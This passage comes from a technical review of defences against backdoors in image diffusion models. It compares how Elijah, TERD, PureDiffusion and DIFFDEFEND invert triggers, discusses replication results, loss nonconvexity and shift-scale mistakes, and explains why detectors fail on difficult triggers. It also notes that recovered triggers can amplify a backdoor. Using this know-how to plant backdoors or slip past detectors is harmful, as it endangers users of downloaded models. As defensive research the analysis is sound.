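where p(t) is the preceding timestep in the list. For timestep 500 that is 1000, and for 1000 the algorithm goes round to 250. The coefficients start at 1, and the search makes 500 updates with 32 noise draws per timestep. This takes 48,000 network evaluations, or about 15 minutes on an Nvidia RTX A6000.

Because the search learns the coefficients, the defender doesn't have to guess λ. A pattern also has to fit the network's response at three timesteps instead of one. The search gives the network pure noise plus the pattern at all three timesteps, whereas PureDiffusion runs a chain of denoising steps. At timestep 250, a real noisy image contains the original picture at a weight of 0.72 and noise at 0.69. The search omits the picture and uses noise at full strength, so it tests the network on inputs unlike those used in training.

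Each coefficient also has two roles, which conflict for a BadDiffusion model. For the search to add the trigger at the attacker's strength, k_1000 has to be about 0.99. But k_1000 also has to match the trigger's strength in the network's output at timestep 500, which is 0.48. The true trigger therefore doesn't bring this loss to zero at the attacker's strengths.

### The claim that only the true trigger gives zero loss

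Yang and colleagues state a theorem that the loss reaches its minimum of zero if and only if the model has a backdoor and r̂ is the true trigger. They exclude the all-zero pattern by requiring r̂ to have nonzero length.

That condition doesn't exclude every false solution. The loss depends on r̂ only through the products k_t·r̂. If all three coefficients are zero, the network receives ordinary noise and returns an average of about zero, which matches the right-hand side for any r̂. The loss is then about zero on both clean and backdoored models, and the search settings allow the coefficients to fall this far. The loss also can't determine the trigger's strength, since doubling r̂ and halving the coefficients leaves the products unchanged.

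The proof also assumes that a clean network's average output stays near zero whatever pattern the defender adds. But at timestep 1000 the input is almost entirely noise, so an ideal noise predictor would output nearly all of its input, including the pattern. With coefficients of 1, a clean model could therefore satisfy the condition at that timestep for many patterns.

### Results and how far they reach

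In the experiments, using more timesteps improved the search. The trigger error is the mean squared difference between the inverted and the true trigger.

| Timesteps used | Trigger error | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.156 | 92% |
| Two | 0.043 | 98% |
| Three | 0.018 | 99% |

If the true trigger is an 8 × 8 white square with the value 1 in a CIFAR-10 image, an all-zero pattern has an error of 0.0625. An error of 0.018 would therefore mean a fairly close match to such a trigger. A match this close is surprising, since the loss doesn't determine the trigger's strength, and the theorem doesn't explain it.

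The detector uses Elijah's two measurements, the uniformity score and total variation. Its accuracy averaged 99.7% with a random forest trained on 100 clean and 100 backdoored models, and 98.2% with thresholds derived from clean models. The lowest result was 96.0%, for TrojDiff with thresholds. Yang and colleagues don't say whether they followed An and colleagues in leaving the attack being tested out of the forest's training data.

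The repair follows Elijah's approach of training against a frozen copy of the suspect model. It reduced attack success to about 2% and raised FID by 0.02 to 0.04. Detection stayed above 97% for triggers from 4 × 4 to 16 × 16 pixels, and attack success after repair stayed below 2% at poisoning rates from 5% to 30%.

The test collection has the same numbers of clean and backdoored models as Elijah's and covers the same three attacks, all of which fit the loss's assumption of a fixed pattern. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not handle text triggers or shifts that aren't proportional to the pattern. They compare it with Elijah, *Backdoor Sentinel* and UFID but not with TERD, PureDiffusion or Diff-Cleanse, so their results don't show whether three timesteps and learned coefficients work better than the searches published in 2024 and 2025.

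## What happened when other groups tested the methods

In their own experiments, An and colleagues measured nearly perfect detection for Elijah, and Mo and colleagues measured perfect detection for TERD. Both methods did worse when other groups tested them. TERD still worked on familiar triggers but failed on harder ones, and Elijah often did no better than guessing.

Mo and colleagues tested Elijah in 2024 as the baseline for TERD. In 2025, Truong and Le tested Elijah and TERD alongside PureDiffusion in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*. The table compares these tests with the results from the methods' creators. Mo and colleagues' labels were reversed, so the table shows them converted. EDM is a type of continuous-time diffusion model.

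| Method | Tester | Attack | Model | Backdoored / clean models | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Trigger distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elijah | An and colleagues (its creators) | All three | DDPM, NCSN, latent diffusion | 296 / 151 in all | 98.4–100% accuracy | No separate figure | No figure |
| Elijah | Mo and colleagues, trained classifier | BadDiffusion | DDPM | 120 / 100 | 51.67% | 0% | 32.90 |
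| Elijah | Same | TrojDiff | DDPM | 120 / 100 | 100% | 100% | 22.60 |
| Elijah | Same | VillanDiffusion | EDM | 120 / 100 | 62.33% | 97% | 43.03 |
| Elijah | Mo and colleagues, clean-only thresholds | BadDiffusion | DDPM | 120 / 100 | 21.55% | 32% | 32.90 |
| Elijah | Same | TrojDiff | DDPM | 120 / 100 | 47.50% | 40% | 22.60 |
| Elijah | Same | VillanDiffusion | EDM | 120 / 100 | 58.33% | 50% | 43.03 |
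| Elijah | Truong and Le, default triggers | BadDiffusion | DDPM | 200 / 100 in all | 89.12% | 53.23% | 34.61 |
| Elijah | Same | TrojDiff | DDPM | Same | 43.22% | 12.77% | 24.75 |
| Elijah | Same | VillanDiffusion | DDPM or score-based | Same | 11.53% | 39.92% | 39.64 |
| Elijah | Truong and Le, difficult triggers | BadDiffusion | DDPM | Same | 25.04% | 49.89% | 37.56 |
| Elijah | Same | TrojDiff | DDPM | Same | 15.87% | 17.23% | 25.01 |
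| Elijah | Same | VillanDiffusion | DDPM or score-based | Same | 8.24% | 31.55% | 31.63 |
| TERD | Mo and colleagues (its creators) | All three | DDPM, EDM | 120 / 100 per attack | 100% | 0% | 4.26–30.03 |
| TERD | Truong and Le, default triggers | BadDiffusion | DDPM | 200 / 100 in all | 96.20% | 0% | 18.32 |
| TERD | Same | TrojDiff | DDPM | Same | 92.54% | 0% | 4.88 |
| TERD | Same | VillanDiffusion | DDPM or score-based | Same | 88.85% | 3.91% | 27.50 |
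| TERD | Truong and Le, difficult triggers | BadDiffusion | DDPM | Same | 11.74% | 0% | 28.53 |
| TERD | Same | TrojDiff | DDPM | Same | 65.46% | 0% | 15.55 |
| TERD | Same | VillanDiffusion | DDPM or score-based | Same | 5.75% | 13.77% | 26.77 |

Elijah's detection rates mean little without its false alarm rates. In Mo and colleagues' TrojDiff test, the trained classifier flagged every backdoored model, but also every clean one. On VillanDiffusion, it flagged 62% of the backdoored models and 97% of the clean ones. The classifier was useful only on BadDiffusion, where it flagged about half of the backdoored models and no clean ones. In four of Truong and Le's six tests, Elijah also flagged clean models more often than backdoored ones.

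Some of the figures don't match the stated numbers of models. With 120 backdoored models, a detection rate has to be a multiple of 1/120, but 21.55% and 62.33% aren't. Most of Truong and Le's false alarm rates aren't whole percentages, as they would be for one run on 100 clean models. The figures may be averages over several runs or come from slightly different numbers of models. The discrepancies are too small to affect the comparison.

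### Similar searches, different verdicts

The two groups disagree about how often Elijah detects a backdoor, but they report similar distances between the trigger its search recovers and the real one. On default triggers, these distances differ by less than 10% for each attack. For TERD, the differences are below 15%. This suggests that both groups ran the searches in much the same way, though it doesn't prove that the searches ended at the same patterns. The main disagreement over Elijah therefore probably comes from its second stage, in which the defender decides whether the model is backdoored.

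The BadDiffusion results fit this explanation. Mo and colleagues' classifier detected 52% of the backdoored models and flagged no clean ones, while Truong and Le's version detected 89% but also flagged 53% of the clean ones. Two classifiers using the same unreliable measurement would differ in this way if Mo and colleagues' had the stricter cut-off.

The distances also show that Elijah recovered little of the trigger. Its random starting pattern is already about 32 away from a 14 × 14 white patch, so final distances of 33 and 35 for BadDiffusion are no better than the starting point would be for a trigger of that kind. The search may still have found another pattern that produces the target, which is all An and colleagues' detector needs.

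### The models used to fit the detector

Mo and colleagues' false alarm rates give a clue to what went wrong in the second stage. Elijah's classifier passed every clean model in the BadDiffusion test and flagged every clean model in the TrojDiff test, although both tests used DDPM on CIFAR-10. The attack being tested should not affect these results, because a clean model has no trigger or target. Either the two sets of clean models came from different training code, or Mo and colleagues generated images from them in different ways. Both are possible, since TrojDiff has its own code for training and sampling.

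A classifier fitted to models from one source could easily misjudge models from another. Judging by their discussion of the results, Mo and colleagues seem to have fitted Elijah's classifier to the same narrow set as TERD's, which had only five clean models. An and colleagues had used about 120 clean models and backdoored models from several attacks. With so few clean examples, a classifier learns very little about how much clean models vary and may flag any model unlike those five.

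A related problem is that the clean-only thresholds can produce more false alarms than intended. Elijah's rule should flag about 5% of clean models if those models resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Mo and colleagues set their threshold with 100 clean models trained with BadDiffusion's code, but the false alarm rate was 32% even in the BadDiffusion test. The clean test models must have differed from those 100 models, or Mo and colleagues must have applied a different rule.

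TERD made no errors with the same narrow set of reference models, so its measurements evidently transfer better from one source to another than Elijah's do. This helps a company that has few models for comparison. But the test didn't show how Elijah would have done with the broader reference set from its original paper.

### Targets, models and settings

Elijah was also at a disadvantage because of the choice of targets. In 80 of the 120 TrojDiff models that Mo and colleagues tested, the target was a whole class of images, which doesn't suit Elijah's uniformity score. Jiang and colleagues describe Elijah's repair as limited to backdoors with a single target image, so these models tested Elijah on a task it wasn't designed for. The test is still fair, because the TrojDiff paper had already demonstrated such targets and a defender might face them.

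For VillanDiffusion, Mo and colleagues used EDM, which was not in An and colleagues' collection. They kept the settings from Elijah's paper, but the number of search rounds in that paper depends on the type of model, and it isn't obvious which number suits EDM. An and colleagues had also tuned the shift scale of 0.5 to their own collection, so a group that keeps this value is testing how well it works on a different collection.

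Backdoors also vary in strength, and in Truong and Le's 2024 experiments even the attacker's own trigger didn't always work. The small stop sign produced the hat in 87.5% of attempts and the large one in 75%, while the first warning sign produced the cat in only 62.5%. If a network has learned a backdoor imperfectly, the true trigger will also have a higher loss in the search.

The poisoning rate strongly affects how closely triggered images match the target. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, reported that the mean squared error between BadDiffusion's triggered images and the target was 0.02 when 10% of the training examples carried the trigger and about 0.00003 at 30%. The larger error at 10% may help explain why Truong and Le found that Elijah and TERD had particular difficulty at that rate. However, An and colleagues and Mo and colleagues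 reported full detection at even lower rates. The tests differed in the triggers they used and in what they measured. Truong and Le counted how often the inverted trigger produced the target, which is harder to achieve than flagging the model.

### TERD on harder triggers

TERD's results changed much less when another group repeated its creators' tests with similar triggers. Truong and Le measured detection rates of 89% to 96% on default triggers, with few false alarms. On difficult triggers the rate fell to 65% for TrojDiff, 12% for BadDiffusion and 6% for VillanDiffusion. There were still no false alarms for BadDiffusion, so the detector would almost always have returned "clean", giving a defender no sign that it was failing.

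Truong and Le also ran the searches on eight combinations of trigger and target and measured how often the inverted triggers activated the backdoor. On DDPM models, TERD succeeded for the house trigger with either target and for the first warning sign with the cat target. In these three cases, its inverted triggers worked in 94% to 97% of attempts and were at a distance of about 13 from the true trigger. Its other five never worked, and their distances were around 40. Elijah's inverted triggers were less accurate in the three cases where TERD succeeded, but they worked at least sometimes in seven of the eight. The average attack success rate over all eight was 56% for Elijah and 36% for TERD. On score-based models, the averages were closer, at 58% for Elijah and 50% for TERD.

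How hard a trigger is to recover also depends on the target. With the first warning sign as the trigger, TERD's pattern worked 97% of the time when the target was the cat and never when it was the hat. "Difficult triggers" is therefore a loose label for difficult combinations of trigger and target, and a defender who knew the trigger's shape still couldn't predict whether the search would succeed.

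But the low detection rates are hard to reconcile with the distances. If the large stop sign has values between −1 and 1, its length is at most 31.2. TERD's pattern was 39.89 away from that trigger, so the pattern's own length was at least 8.7, whereas a clean model is supposed to give a pattern close to zero. The detection rates could still be low if the searches on clean models also ended well away from zero, which would have raised the threshold and let backdoored models through.

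### Testers with a rival method

Four groups compared Elijah with methods of their own: Mo and colleagues with TERD, Truong and Le with PureDiffusion, Jiang and colleagues with Diff-Cleanse, and, in 2026, Yang and colleagues with DIFFDEFEND. Jiang and colleagues write that Elijah failed to identify backdoors effectively in their experiments. A group comparing its own method with an older one has a reason to tune its own carefully and run the older one with default settings.

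Some evidence suggests that Truong and Le ran TERD fairly. On default triggers, their trigger distances for TERD were lower than Mo and colleagues' own for two of the three attacks, which would be unlikely if they had set it up badly. Their choice of test cases is a bigger concern. They designed the complex-trigger experiments to challenge existing defences, so a detection rate of 12% describes cases they expected to be hard, not how often TERD would miss a backdoor in a model that a company downloads. However, an attacker can also choose a complex trigger, such as a warning sign instead of a grey box.

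### The BackdoorDM benchmark

Lin and colleagues, who had no defence of their own to promote, benchmarked nine attacks and four defences. Two of the defences, Elijah and TERD, recover triggers from the noise. They used DDPM on CIFAR-10, with a poisoning rate of 10% and a picture of a cat as the target. The trigger was Hello Kitty for TrojDiff and a grey box for BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion. Lin and colleagues added InviBackdoor, an attack that optimises its trigger to be hard to see.

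Lin and colleagues measured Elijah's repair by comparing images generated with the trigger to the target, both before and after the repair. A successful repair should make the error between them much larger while leaving FID nearly unchanged. The table adds the changes they report to the scores from before the repair.

| Attack | Error from target before repair | Error after | FID before | FID after |
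|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 0.02 | 0.36 | 18.21 | 18.57 |
| TrojDiff | 0.07 | 0.11 | 19.71 | 31.36 |
| VillanDiffusion | 0.03 | 0.16 | 13.50 | 15.03 |
| InviBackdoor | 0.095 | 0.095 | 58.19 | 18.93 |

Lin and colleagues also ran the BadDiffusion model with the DDIM sampler, for which the attack wasn't designed, and the error was 0.36, the same as after Elijah's repair. The repair therefore disabled the BadDiffusion backdoor about as thoroughly as an incompatible sampler does, and it barely reduced image quality. This agrees with An and colleagues' results.

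An and colleagues reported that the repair stopped TrojDiff completely and worsened FID by about 4%. In Lin and colleagues' benchmark, the triggered images stayed close to the target and FID worsened by 59%. Varied targets, which hurt Elijah in Mo and colleagues' test, can't be the reason, because the benchmark used a single target picture. Image quality may have dropped because Lin and colleagues ran the repair for 500 epochs on TrojDiff, compared with only 11 on BadDiffusion. On InviBackdoor, the repair didn't affect the backdoor but greatly improved the ordinary images, probably because the extra training on clean pictures undid damage from the attack.

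Lin and colleagues call the performance of current defences "limited", including that of two defences against triggers in text prompts. They base this judgement on one combination of trigger and target for each attack, so it provides less evidence about how results vary than the rival groups' tests do.

TERD did better in the benchmark. When Lin and colleagues used it to screen starting noise for BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion, it caught all the triggered inputs and rejected no ordinary ones, as Mo and colleagues had found. Both groups used these triggers, and screening works even when the recovered pattern is fairly inaccurate, so this success doesn't conflict with TERD's failures on warning signs and large stop signs. Lin and colleagues didn't test whether TERD or Elijah can tell a backdoored model from a clean one, where the rival groups' results differ most. Their benchmark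 also leaves out PureDiffusion and doesn't test Diff-Cleanse.

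## Why the optimisation can end in the wrong place

Gradient descent changes a candidate pattern only in the direction that lowers the loss at its current position, so it can stop at a useless pattern even if the attacker's trigger has a lower loss. Even if it finds the pattern with the lowest possible loss, that pattern may not be the trigger.

The first kind of failure can't happen with a convex loss. A loss L is convex if, for any two patterns u and v and any s between 0 and 1,

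L(s·u + (1−s)·v) ≤ s·L(u) + (1−s)·L(v).

A loss is convex if its value for a blend of two patterns never lies above the straight line between its values for the two patterns separately. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so small enough steps downhill lead to the lowest value from any starting point. A nonconvex loss doesn't always meet this condition and can have several valleys with ridges between them.

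The losses in Elijah, TERD and PureDiffusion all measure the size of a difference between arrays of numbers. Size is a convex function, so without TERD's reward for size, the losses would be convex if the network's output changed linearly with the pattern. But the noise predictor is a deep network with many nonlinear layers, and the attacker has trained it to respond differently to one pattern, so the losses need not be convex.

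### A toy search with a trigger at 4

A hypothetical example with a single-number trigger shows how this can make Elijah's search fail. Suppose the true trigger is 4 and λ is 0.5. On average, the network returns the candidate r̂ unchanged unless r̂ is between 3 and 5. As r̂ increases from 3 to 4, the average output falls in a straight line from 3 to 2. As r̂ increases from 4 to 5, the average output rises from 2 to 5. Elijah's loss is the distance between the average output and 0.5·r̂.

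| Candidate r̂ | Average output | Elijah's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 |

The loss is nonconvex: it is zero at both 0 and 4 but 1 at their midpoint. Elijah's search starts between 0 and 1, where descending the loss leads to 0. It would reach the trigger at 4 only if it started above 3.

The loss also has a local minimum near r̂ = 0 in real models. When r̂ is zero, nothing is added to the noise, so the network's output averages about zero and nearly matches λ·r̂, which is also zero. Elijah's loss has no term that rules this solution out.

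An image-sized search may meet a similar ridge, depending on how the network responds to a faint copy of the trigger. None of the papers measures this response. At the final timestep, BadDiffusion trains the network on noise with either the full trigger or no trigger. A network that minimised its training error would respond to an input as ordinary noise until the input more closely resembled triggered noise, then switch. For a white 14 × 14 patch, the switch would come at about half the trigger's full strength, with a loss of about 6 just before it.

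The network could do almost as well with a simpler rule, halving whatever part of its input matches the trigger, whether that part came from the trigger or from chance. This adds only about 0.25 to the squared error per image, compared with an error of 3,072 for a network that always returns zero. Under this rule there would be no ridge, because every fainter copy of the trigger would also have zero loss.

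### The wrong shift scale

Elijah's loss also depends on a guess at λ. The BadDiffusion training loss of Chou and colleagues sets the correct value at √(1−ᾱ_t)/(1+√α_t). At the final timestep the numerator is almost 1, so λ ≈ 1/(1+√α_T). With the usual β_T of 0.02, α_T is 0.98 and λ is about 0.5025.

The value is close to a half because one noising step adds noise with a variance of 0.02 but shrinks the image by only about 1%. The attack adds about 1% of the trigger in the same step. The sampler subtracts about 2% of the network's output, so the output has to contain about half the trigger to remove that 1%.

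The value of 0.5 that An and colleagues found by trial and error is therefore almost exact for BadDiffusion. In an appendix, they list the attack's formula with its sign reversed.

Mo and colleagues state that the limit is 1. They probably confused α_T, which describes one noising step, with ᾱ_T, which describes all the steps together and is close to zero. Putting ᾱ_T in the denominator gives 0.994. Chou and colleagues' definitions and loss both use the single-step α_t in the denominator, so 0.5025 is correct. Their text mistakenly gives the trigger in the noisy image a weight of √(1−ᾱ_t) instead of 1−√ᾱ_t, but these are 1.000 and 0.994 at the final timestep, and the mistake doesn't change λ.

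The mistake doesn't affect TERD, which doesn't use λ, but it would ruin Elijah's search. At the final timestep, an ideal clean network returns nearly all of its input, including any added pattern, which corresponds to a scale of 1. The table gives Elijah's loss for three guesses, as a multiple of the pattern's length. These values are calculated from the formulas, not measured in an experiment.

| Network and pattern | Actual scale | Loss if λ = 0 | Loss if λ = 0.5 | Loss if λ = 1 |
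|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion, true trigger | 0.5025 | 0.5025 | 0.0025 | 0.4975 |
| TrojDiff, true trigger | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ideal clean network, any pattern | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

With a guess of 1, every pattern has zero loss on a clean network, while BadDiffusion's true trigger has a high loss. With Elijah's guess of 0.5, the loss for TrojDiff's true trigger is no lower than the loss for an arbitrary pattern on a clean network. For example, a Hello Kitty trigger with a length of 22 would have a loss of 11, while the all-zero pattern would have a loss close to zero.

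In the toy example, a TrojDiff network would return 0 instead of 2 at the true trigger, 4. If its output still changes in straight lines between 3 and 5, the loss is 2 at the trigger and falls to zero at about 3.4 and 4.4. Gradient descent that starts near the trigger, on either side, would then move away from it.

A defender can repeat the search with several values of λ. An and colleagues tested eleven values from 0 to 1. Trying them all takes eleven times the computation of a single search and creates eleven chances to flag a clean model by mistake. The range may still not include the right value for VillanDiffusion. Mo and colleagues give VillanDiffusion's scale as H(t)/g(t)², where g(t) belongs to the ordinary noising process and the attacker chooses H(t). The attacker can therefore change the scale at the final timestep by adding more or less of the trigger there.

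### When TERD's two errors agree by accident

TERD avoids the guess by minimising a lower bound on the attacker's loss, but this bound also has false minima. It is zero for any pattern that causes the same error regardless of the noise.

Suppose the candidate pattern is 1 at some pixel, the two noise values there are 0.3 and −1.2, and a clean network returns its inputs unchanged. The outputs are 1.3 and −0.2, so both errors are 1. Subtracting one from the other gives zero, which removes the part of the error that showed the pattern was wrong. With λ = 0.5, the attacker's loss for the same pattern would be 0.5 at that pixel.

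The same happens with any linear network. If M(x, t) = k·x for some number k, the difference between the errors is

e_1 − e_2 = (k·b(t) − 1)·(ε_1 − ε_2),

which doesn't contain r̂ at all. The bound is completely flat, and only TERD's reward for size can move the pattern. It pushes the pattern outwards, so the search on an ideal clean network would end near its random starting point or slightly further from zero.

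Mo and colleagues expect the opposite, a pattern close to zero. They explain that "there are non-zero solutions for them", meaning clean models, but their argument seems to need "no non-zero solutions". Taken literally, the printed sentence is correct for the linear case.

TERD's model test therefore depends on how real networks respond to unfamiliar inputs, which the derivation leaves out. These networks are only approximately linear at the final timestep. If an added pattern moves the input far from the training data, the errors may start to vary with the noise, and the search would then tend to shrink the pattern. The strength of this effect could differ between architectures and training runs, and TERD's loss does not control it.

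This may be why TERD's first stage alone flagged two thirds of clean models, since that stage uses only timesteps where the network is nearly linear. The second stage also tests the network close to timestep 0, where the network has to separate a little noise from a picture and can't do so by returning a multiple of its input. A large pattern on a clean model should lead to a strange picture and uneven errors. PureDiffusion's consistency loss has the same weakness as TERD's first stage, because it also compares two errors and uses only the noisy end of the process.

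### What failed searches looked like

The arguments so far concern simplified networks, but Truong and Le also recorded several complete failures in experiments, where the inverted trigger never produced the target. Elijah and TERD both failed on the large stop sign in DDPM models and on the second warning sign in score-based models. Truong and Le describe the resulting images as highly random and left out uniformity scores for them, which they considered meaningless.

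The calculation that put TERD's pattern for the large stop sign well away from zero gives a length of at least 9 for Elijah's pattern for that sign, and at least 16 for TERD's pattern for the small stop sign. A search using these losses could shrink the pattern to zero, as in the toy example, but in these cases it ended at a substantial pattern with no useful effect.

Mo and colleagues also don't report a search without TERD's reward for size, which would show how often their loss collapses. They did test an attacker who scales the trigger itself down towards zero. TERD's detection got worse when the scale was very low, for instance 0.1 with TrojDiff. At that strength the triggered and ordinary noise largely overlap, and the attack also severely damaged the model's ordinary images. The experiment doesn't show whether the search failed or accurately recovered a pattern too faint to flag.

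Chou and colleagues observed a collapse when they tried the defence that perturbs the network's neurons. On a model with a 50% poisoning rate and a learning rate of 0.0001, the error between the recovered image and the target fell from 0.035 to 0.013 over three epochs, then jumped to 0.106 in the fourth and stayed there. They also show a similar search that ended at a black image, on a model with a 5% poisoning rate.

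Halving the learning rate prevented the jump within the five epochs tested, but on the 50% model the error fell only to 0.047. Stopping after the third epoch would have given a better result, but a defender who doesn't know the target can't measure this error. The defence optimises the network's neurons instead of a trigger, so we can't infer from this result how often Elijah or TERD fails.

### Starting points

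The random starting pattern can determine the outcome even without a ridge. For the simpler network described above, which halves any part of its input that matches the trigger, minimising Elijah's loss shrinks everything in the candidate except the part that already matches the trigger. Plain gradient descent therefore ends at whatever part of the starting pattern matched the trigger.

Elijah starts from a pattern of values between 0 and 1, which average 0.5. If the trigger is a white patch with the value 1, this pattern contains a half-strength copy of it. A pattern drawn from Gaussian noise, whose values average zero, would typically contain a copy at about 4% strength.

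For a red sign coded as 1, −1 and −1 in the three colour channels, Elijah's starting point contains a faint negative copy of the sign instead. This would make white boxes easier to recover than coloured signs, but none of the papers tests this explanation. PureDiffusion starts from Gaussian noise and still usually finds a working pattern, so real networks must guide the search in ways that this simple one doesn't.

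The obvious remedy is to run the search from several starting points, which An and colleagues did not do in their main test. Ten runs of Elijah on a CIFAR-10 model take about 100,000 network evaluations plus the gradients. The defender can't just keep the pattern with the lowest loss, because it could be all zeros. Testing the ten patterns by generating 16 images with each takes another 160,000 evaluations with the ordinary sampler. For TERD, ten searches on a BadDiffusion model would take almost two hours on an A100.

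The two-stage searches of TERD and PureDiffusion need only one run, but any large mistake in the first stage carries over into the second. Attackers have an easier problem because they can start from their own trigger, which defenders don't have. Truong and Le started from the attacker's trigger when they used their method to strengthen a backdoor, and the result worked every time on models with at least 20 epochs of backdoor training.

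### Noisy gradients

The noise left in Elijah's batch average adds up over the whole image. For a 32 × 32 model with 100 draws, its length is about 5.5. The loss therefore stays near 5.5 instead of reaching zero, even at BadDiffusion's true trigger. This is almost as large as the ridge of 6 calculated for the white patch. At 256 × 256 pixels with 20 draws, the noise has a length of about 99.

Because each round uses new draws, these errors partly cancel over the whole search, but the errors still disturb every update. The effect is greatest where the candidate's values are small. If a value in r̂ is 0.1, an ideal clean network's output differs from 0.5·r̂ by 0.05, while the noise in a 20-draw average is about 0.22.

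Halving the noise requires four times as many draws. A defender without enough memory for a large batch can process it in groups, for example 100 draws at 256 × 256 in five groups of 20. The gradient depends on the average over all five groups, so the defender has to calculate that average first and then run the groups again for the gradient. Each update takes more than five times as long as one with 20 draws.

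Another remedy is to make many small updates with a falling learning rate, as TERD does, so that later updates average out the noise in earlier ones. This takes more updates, and the search may slow down before it has left a bad region. PureDiffusion averages over fewer noise draws in its first stage, using 240 in total (30 updates with 8 draws each), compared with 10,000 for Elijah on a small image model.

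### Long gradient chains

PureDiffusion and the second stage of TERD send the gradient back through a series of denoising steps. Each step multiplies the gradient by a factor that depends on the network's response, and small differences from 1 compound. For an ideal linear network on the DDPM schedule, the gradient shrinks to about 61% of its original size over the first 50 steps and to 0.6% over all thousand. If a network's response made the factor 1.01 at every step, the gradient would grow 1.6 times over 50 steps and about 21,000 times over a thousand. In a real network, the factor also differs between directions in the image, so some parts of the pattern can get large updates while others hardly change.

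Up to 50 steps, Truong and Le's results show no sign that this outweighs the benefit of a longer chain. They didn't test beyond that, and the full denoising process has a thousand steps.

TERD shortens the chain with a ten-step DDIM sampler that covers the whole process, but BadDiffusion's backdoor largely fails with that kind of sampler. Chou and colleagues tested the backdoor with the same stop sign as both trigger and target, at a poisoning rate of 10%. The average error from the target was 0.009 with the ordinary sampler and 0.128 with a 50-step DDIM sampler, close to the 0.148 they measured for a clean model.

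TERD's second stage may therefore use the wrong picture on BadDiffusion models even when r̂ is exactly right. Mo and colleagues don't report what their ten-step sampler generated. Their search still detected every BadDiffusion model they tested, so detecting those triggers can't require an accurate picture. A defender could use the ordinary sampler on BadDiffusion models, but each update would need about a thousand network evaluations instead of fourteen. If the time rose in proportion, the second stage would take roughly nine hours instead of eight minutes.

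## When the recovered trigger is not the attacker's

A search can miss the attacker's trigger and still find another pattern that activates the backdoor. An and colleagues often saw this with Elijah. They concluded that the network learns the trigger imprecisely, so other patterns can replace it, and they considered these substitutes good enough for detecting and removing the backdoor.

Some substitutes work better than the attacker's trigger. When Truong and Le tested the first warning sign with the cat as the target in 2024, the attacker's trigger produced the cat in 62.5% of attempts, Elijah's inverted trigger in 93.75% and PureDiffusion's in 100%. If each rate comes from 16 images, the attacker's trigger failed in six of its attempts and PureDiffusion's in none. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in about 2% of such comparisons, and Truong and Le made ten. PureDiffusion's trigger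 matched the attacker's success rate in six of the other nine and fell short in three. The uniformity scores are stronger evidence, because PureDiffusion's trigger gave more uniform images than the attacker's in eight of the ten combinations.

Whether a search has succeeded therefore depends on how the recovered trigger r̂ will be used. Resembling the attacker's trigger r and producing the target are separate criteria, and a company with a suspect model can't measure r̂ against either. The company wants to use r̂ to judge the model, refuse triggered inputs or repair the network, and a pattern that is good enough for one of these tasks may be useless for another.

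### Distance and attack success can disagree

*A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* reports several experimental cases in which the two measures support different conclusions about the same search.

| Model | Trigger and target | Elijah: distance | Elijah: attack success | TERD: distance | TERD: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | House, cat | 29.33 | 91.23% | 13.89 | 93.67% |
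| Score-based | Stop sign (18 px), hat | 35.01 | 56.35% | 25.78 | 45.77% |
| Score-based | Tree, hat | 37.65 | 58.77% | 28.32 | 46.94% |
| Score-based | Warning sign 1, cat | 32.19 | 56.81% | 28.00 | 43.03% |
| Score-based | Warning sign 1, hat | 33.69 | 72.58% | 36.42 | 8.66% |

With the house and the cat, Elijah's pattern was twice as far from the true trigger as TERD's but worked almost as often. In the next three rows, Elijah's pattern was farther away but worked 11 to 14 percentage points more often. In the last row, the distances differ by less than 3, but Elijah's pattern worked eight times as often.

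Distance still carries some information. On the DDPM models, whenever Elijah and TERD had different success rates, the closer pattern had the higher one. But the 2024 results for the warning sign and the cat go the other way. PureDiffusion's pattern worked every time at a distance of 31.71, while Elijah's was closer, at 29.88, and worked slightly less often. (The text of that paper says PureDiffusion's patterns were closer in every case, which this result contradicts.)

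One reason for the disagreement is that trigger distance treats all differences alike. If the trigger is a white 14 × 14 patch, the all-zero pattern, which has no effect, is about 24 away from it. A pattern that contains the whole patch at full strength, plus random values with a standard deviation of 0.44 across the image, is also about 24 away.

The second pattern could work on a network that switches to its backdoor behaviour when the input looks more like triggered noise than ordinary noise, because that depends only on how much of r the input contains. On average, noise with r̂ added activates the backdoor when r̂·r > ‖r‖²/2, and the network treats everything else in r̂ as noise to remove. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so r̂ can differ from r in many ways without affecting the switch. Real networks don't follow this rule exactly, and unrelated content in r̂ may disturb later denoising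 steps, but a backdoor of this kind would still respond to many patterns besides the exact trigger.

### Refusing triggered inputs

A service that screens users' starting noise needs a pattern that identifies the attacker's inputs, and a pattern that produces the target may not do that. TERD's likelihood test rejects an input z when r̂·z > ‖r̂‖²/2, where r̂ is the recovered trigger. A short calculation shows how well this test works when r̂ is inaccurate.

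A triggered input is z = ε + r, so

r̂·z = r̂·ε + r̂·r.

The first term averages zero and has a standard deviation of ‖r̂‖. The average triggered input is therefore above the threshold by r̂·r − ‖r̂‖²/2. The trigger distance contains the same product:

‖r − r̂‖² = ‖r‖² + ‖r̂‖² − 2·r̂·r.

Solving this for r̂·r, substituting the result and dividing by ‖r̂‖ gives

score = ½(‖r‖² − ‖r − r̂‖²)/‖r̂‖.

The score is the number of standard deviations by which the average triggered input exceeds the threshold. The filter catches about 98% of triggered inputs at a score of 2, half at 0, and about 2% at −2. The formula applies when the trigger leaves the spread of the noise unchanged, as in BadDiffusion. TrojDiff narrows the noise, which adds terms to the formula.

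Two examples with made-up lengths show what matters:

- The true trigger has a length of 40 and the inverted one 34. The distance is 20.69, the average that Mo and colleagues measured for TERD on BadDiffusion. The score is about 17, so the filter catches practically every triggered input.
- The true trigger has a length of 5, the inverted one 4, and the distance is 6. The score is −1.4, so about 92% of triggered inputs pass.

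The distance is less than a third as large in the second example, but the filter still fails because that distance exceeds the length of the true trigger. A faint trigger therefore requires a much more accurate search.

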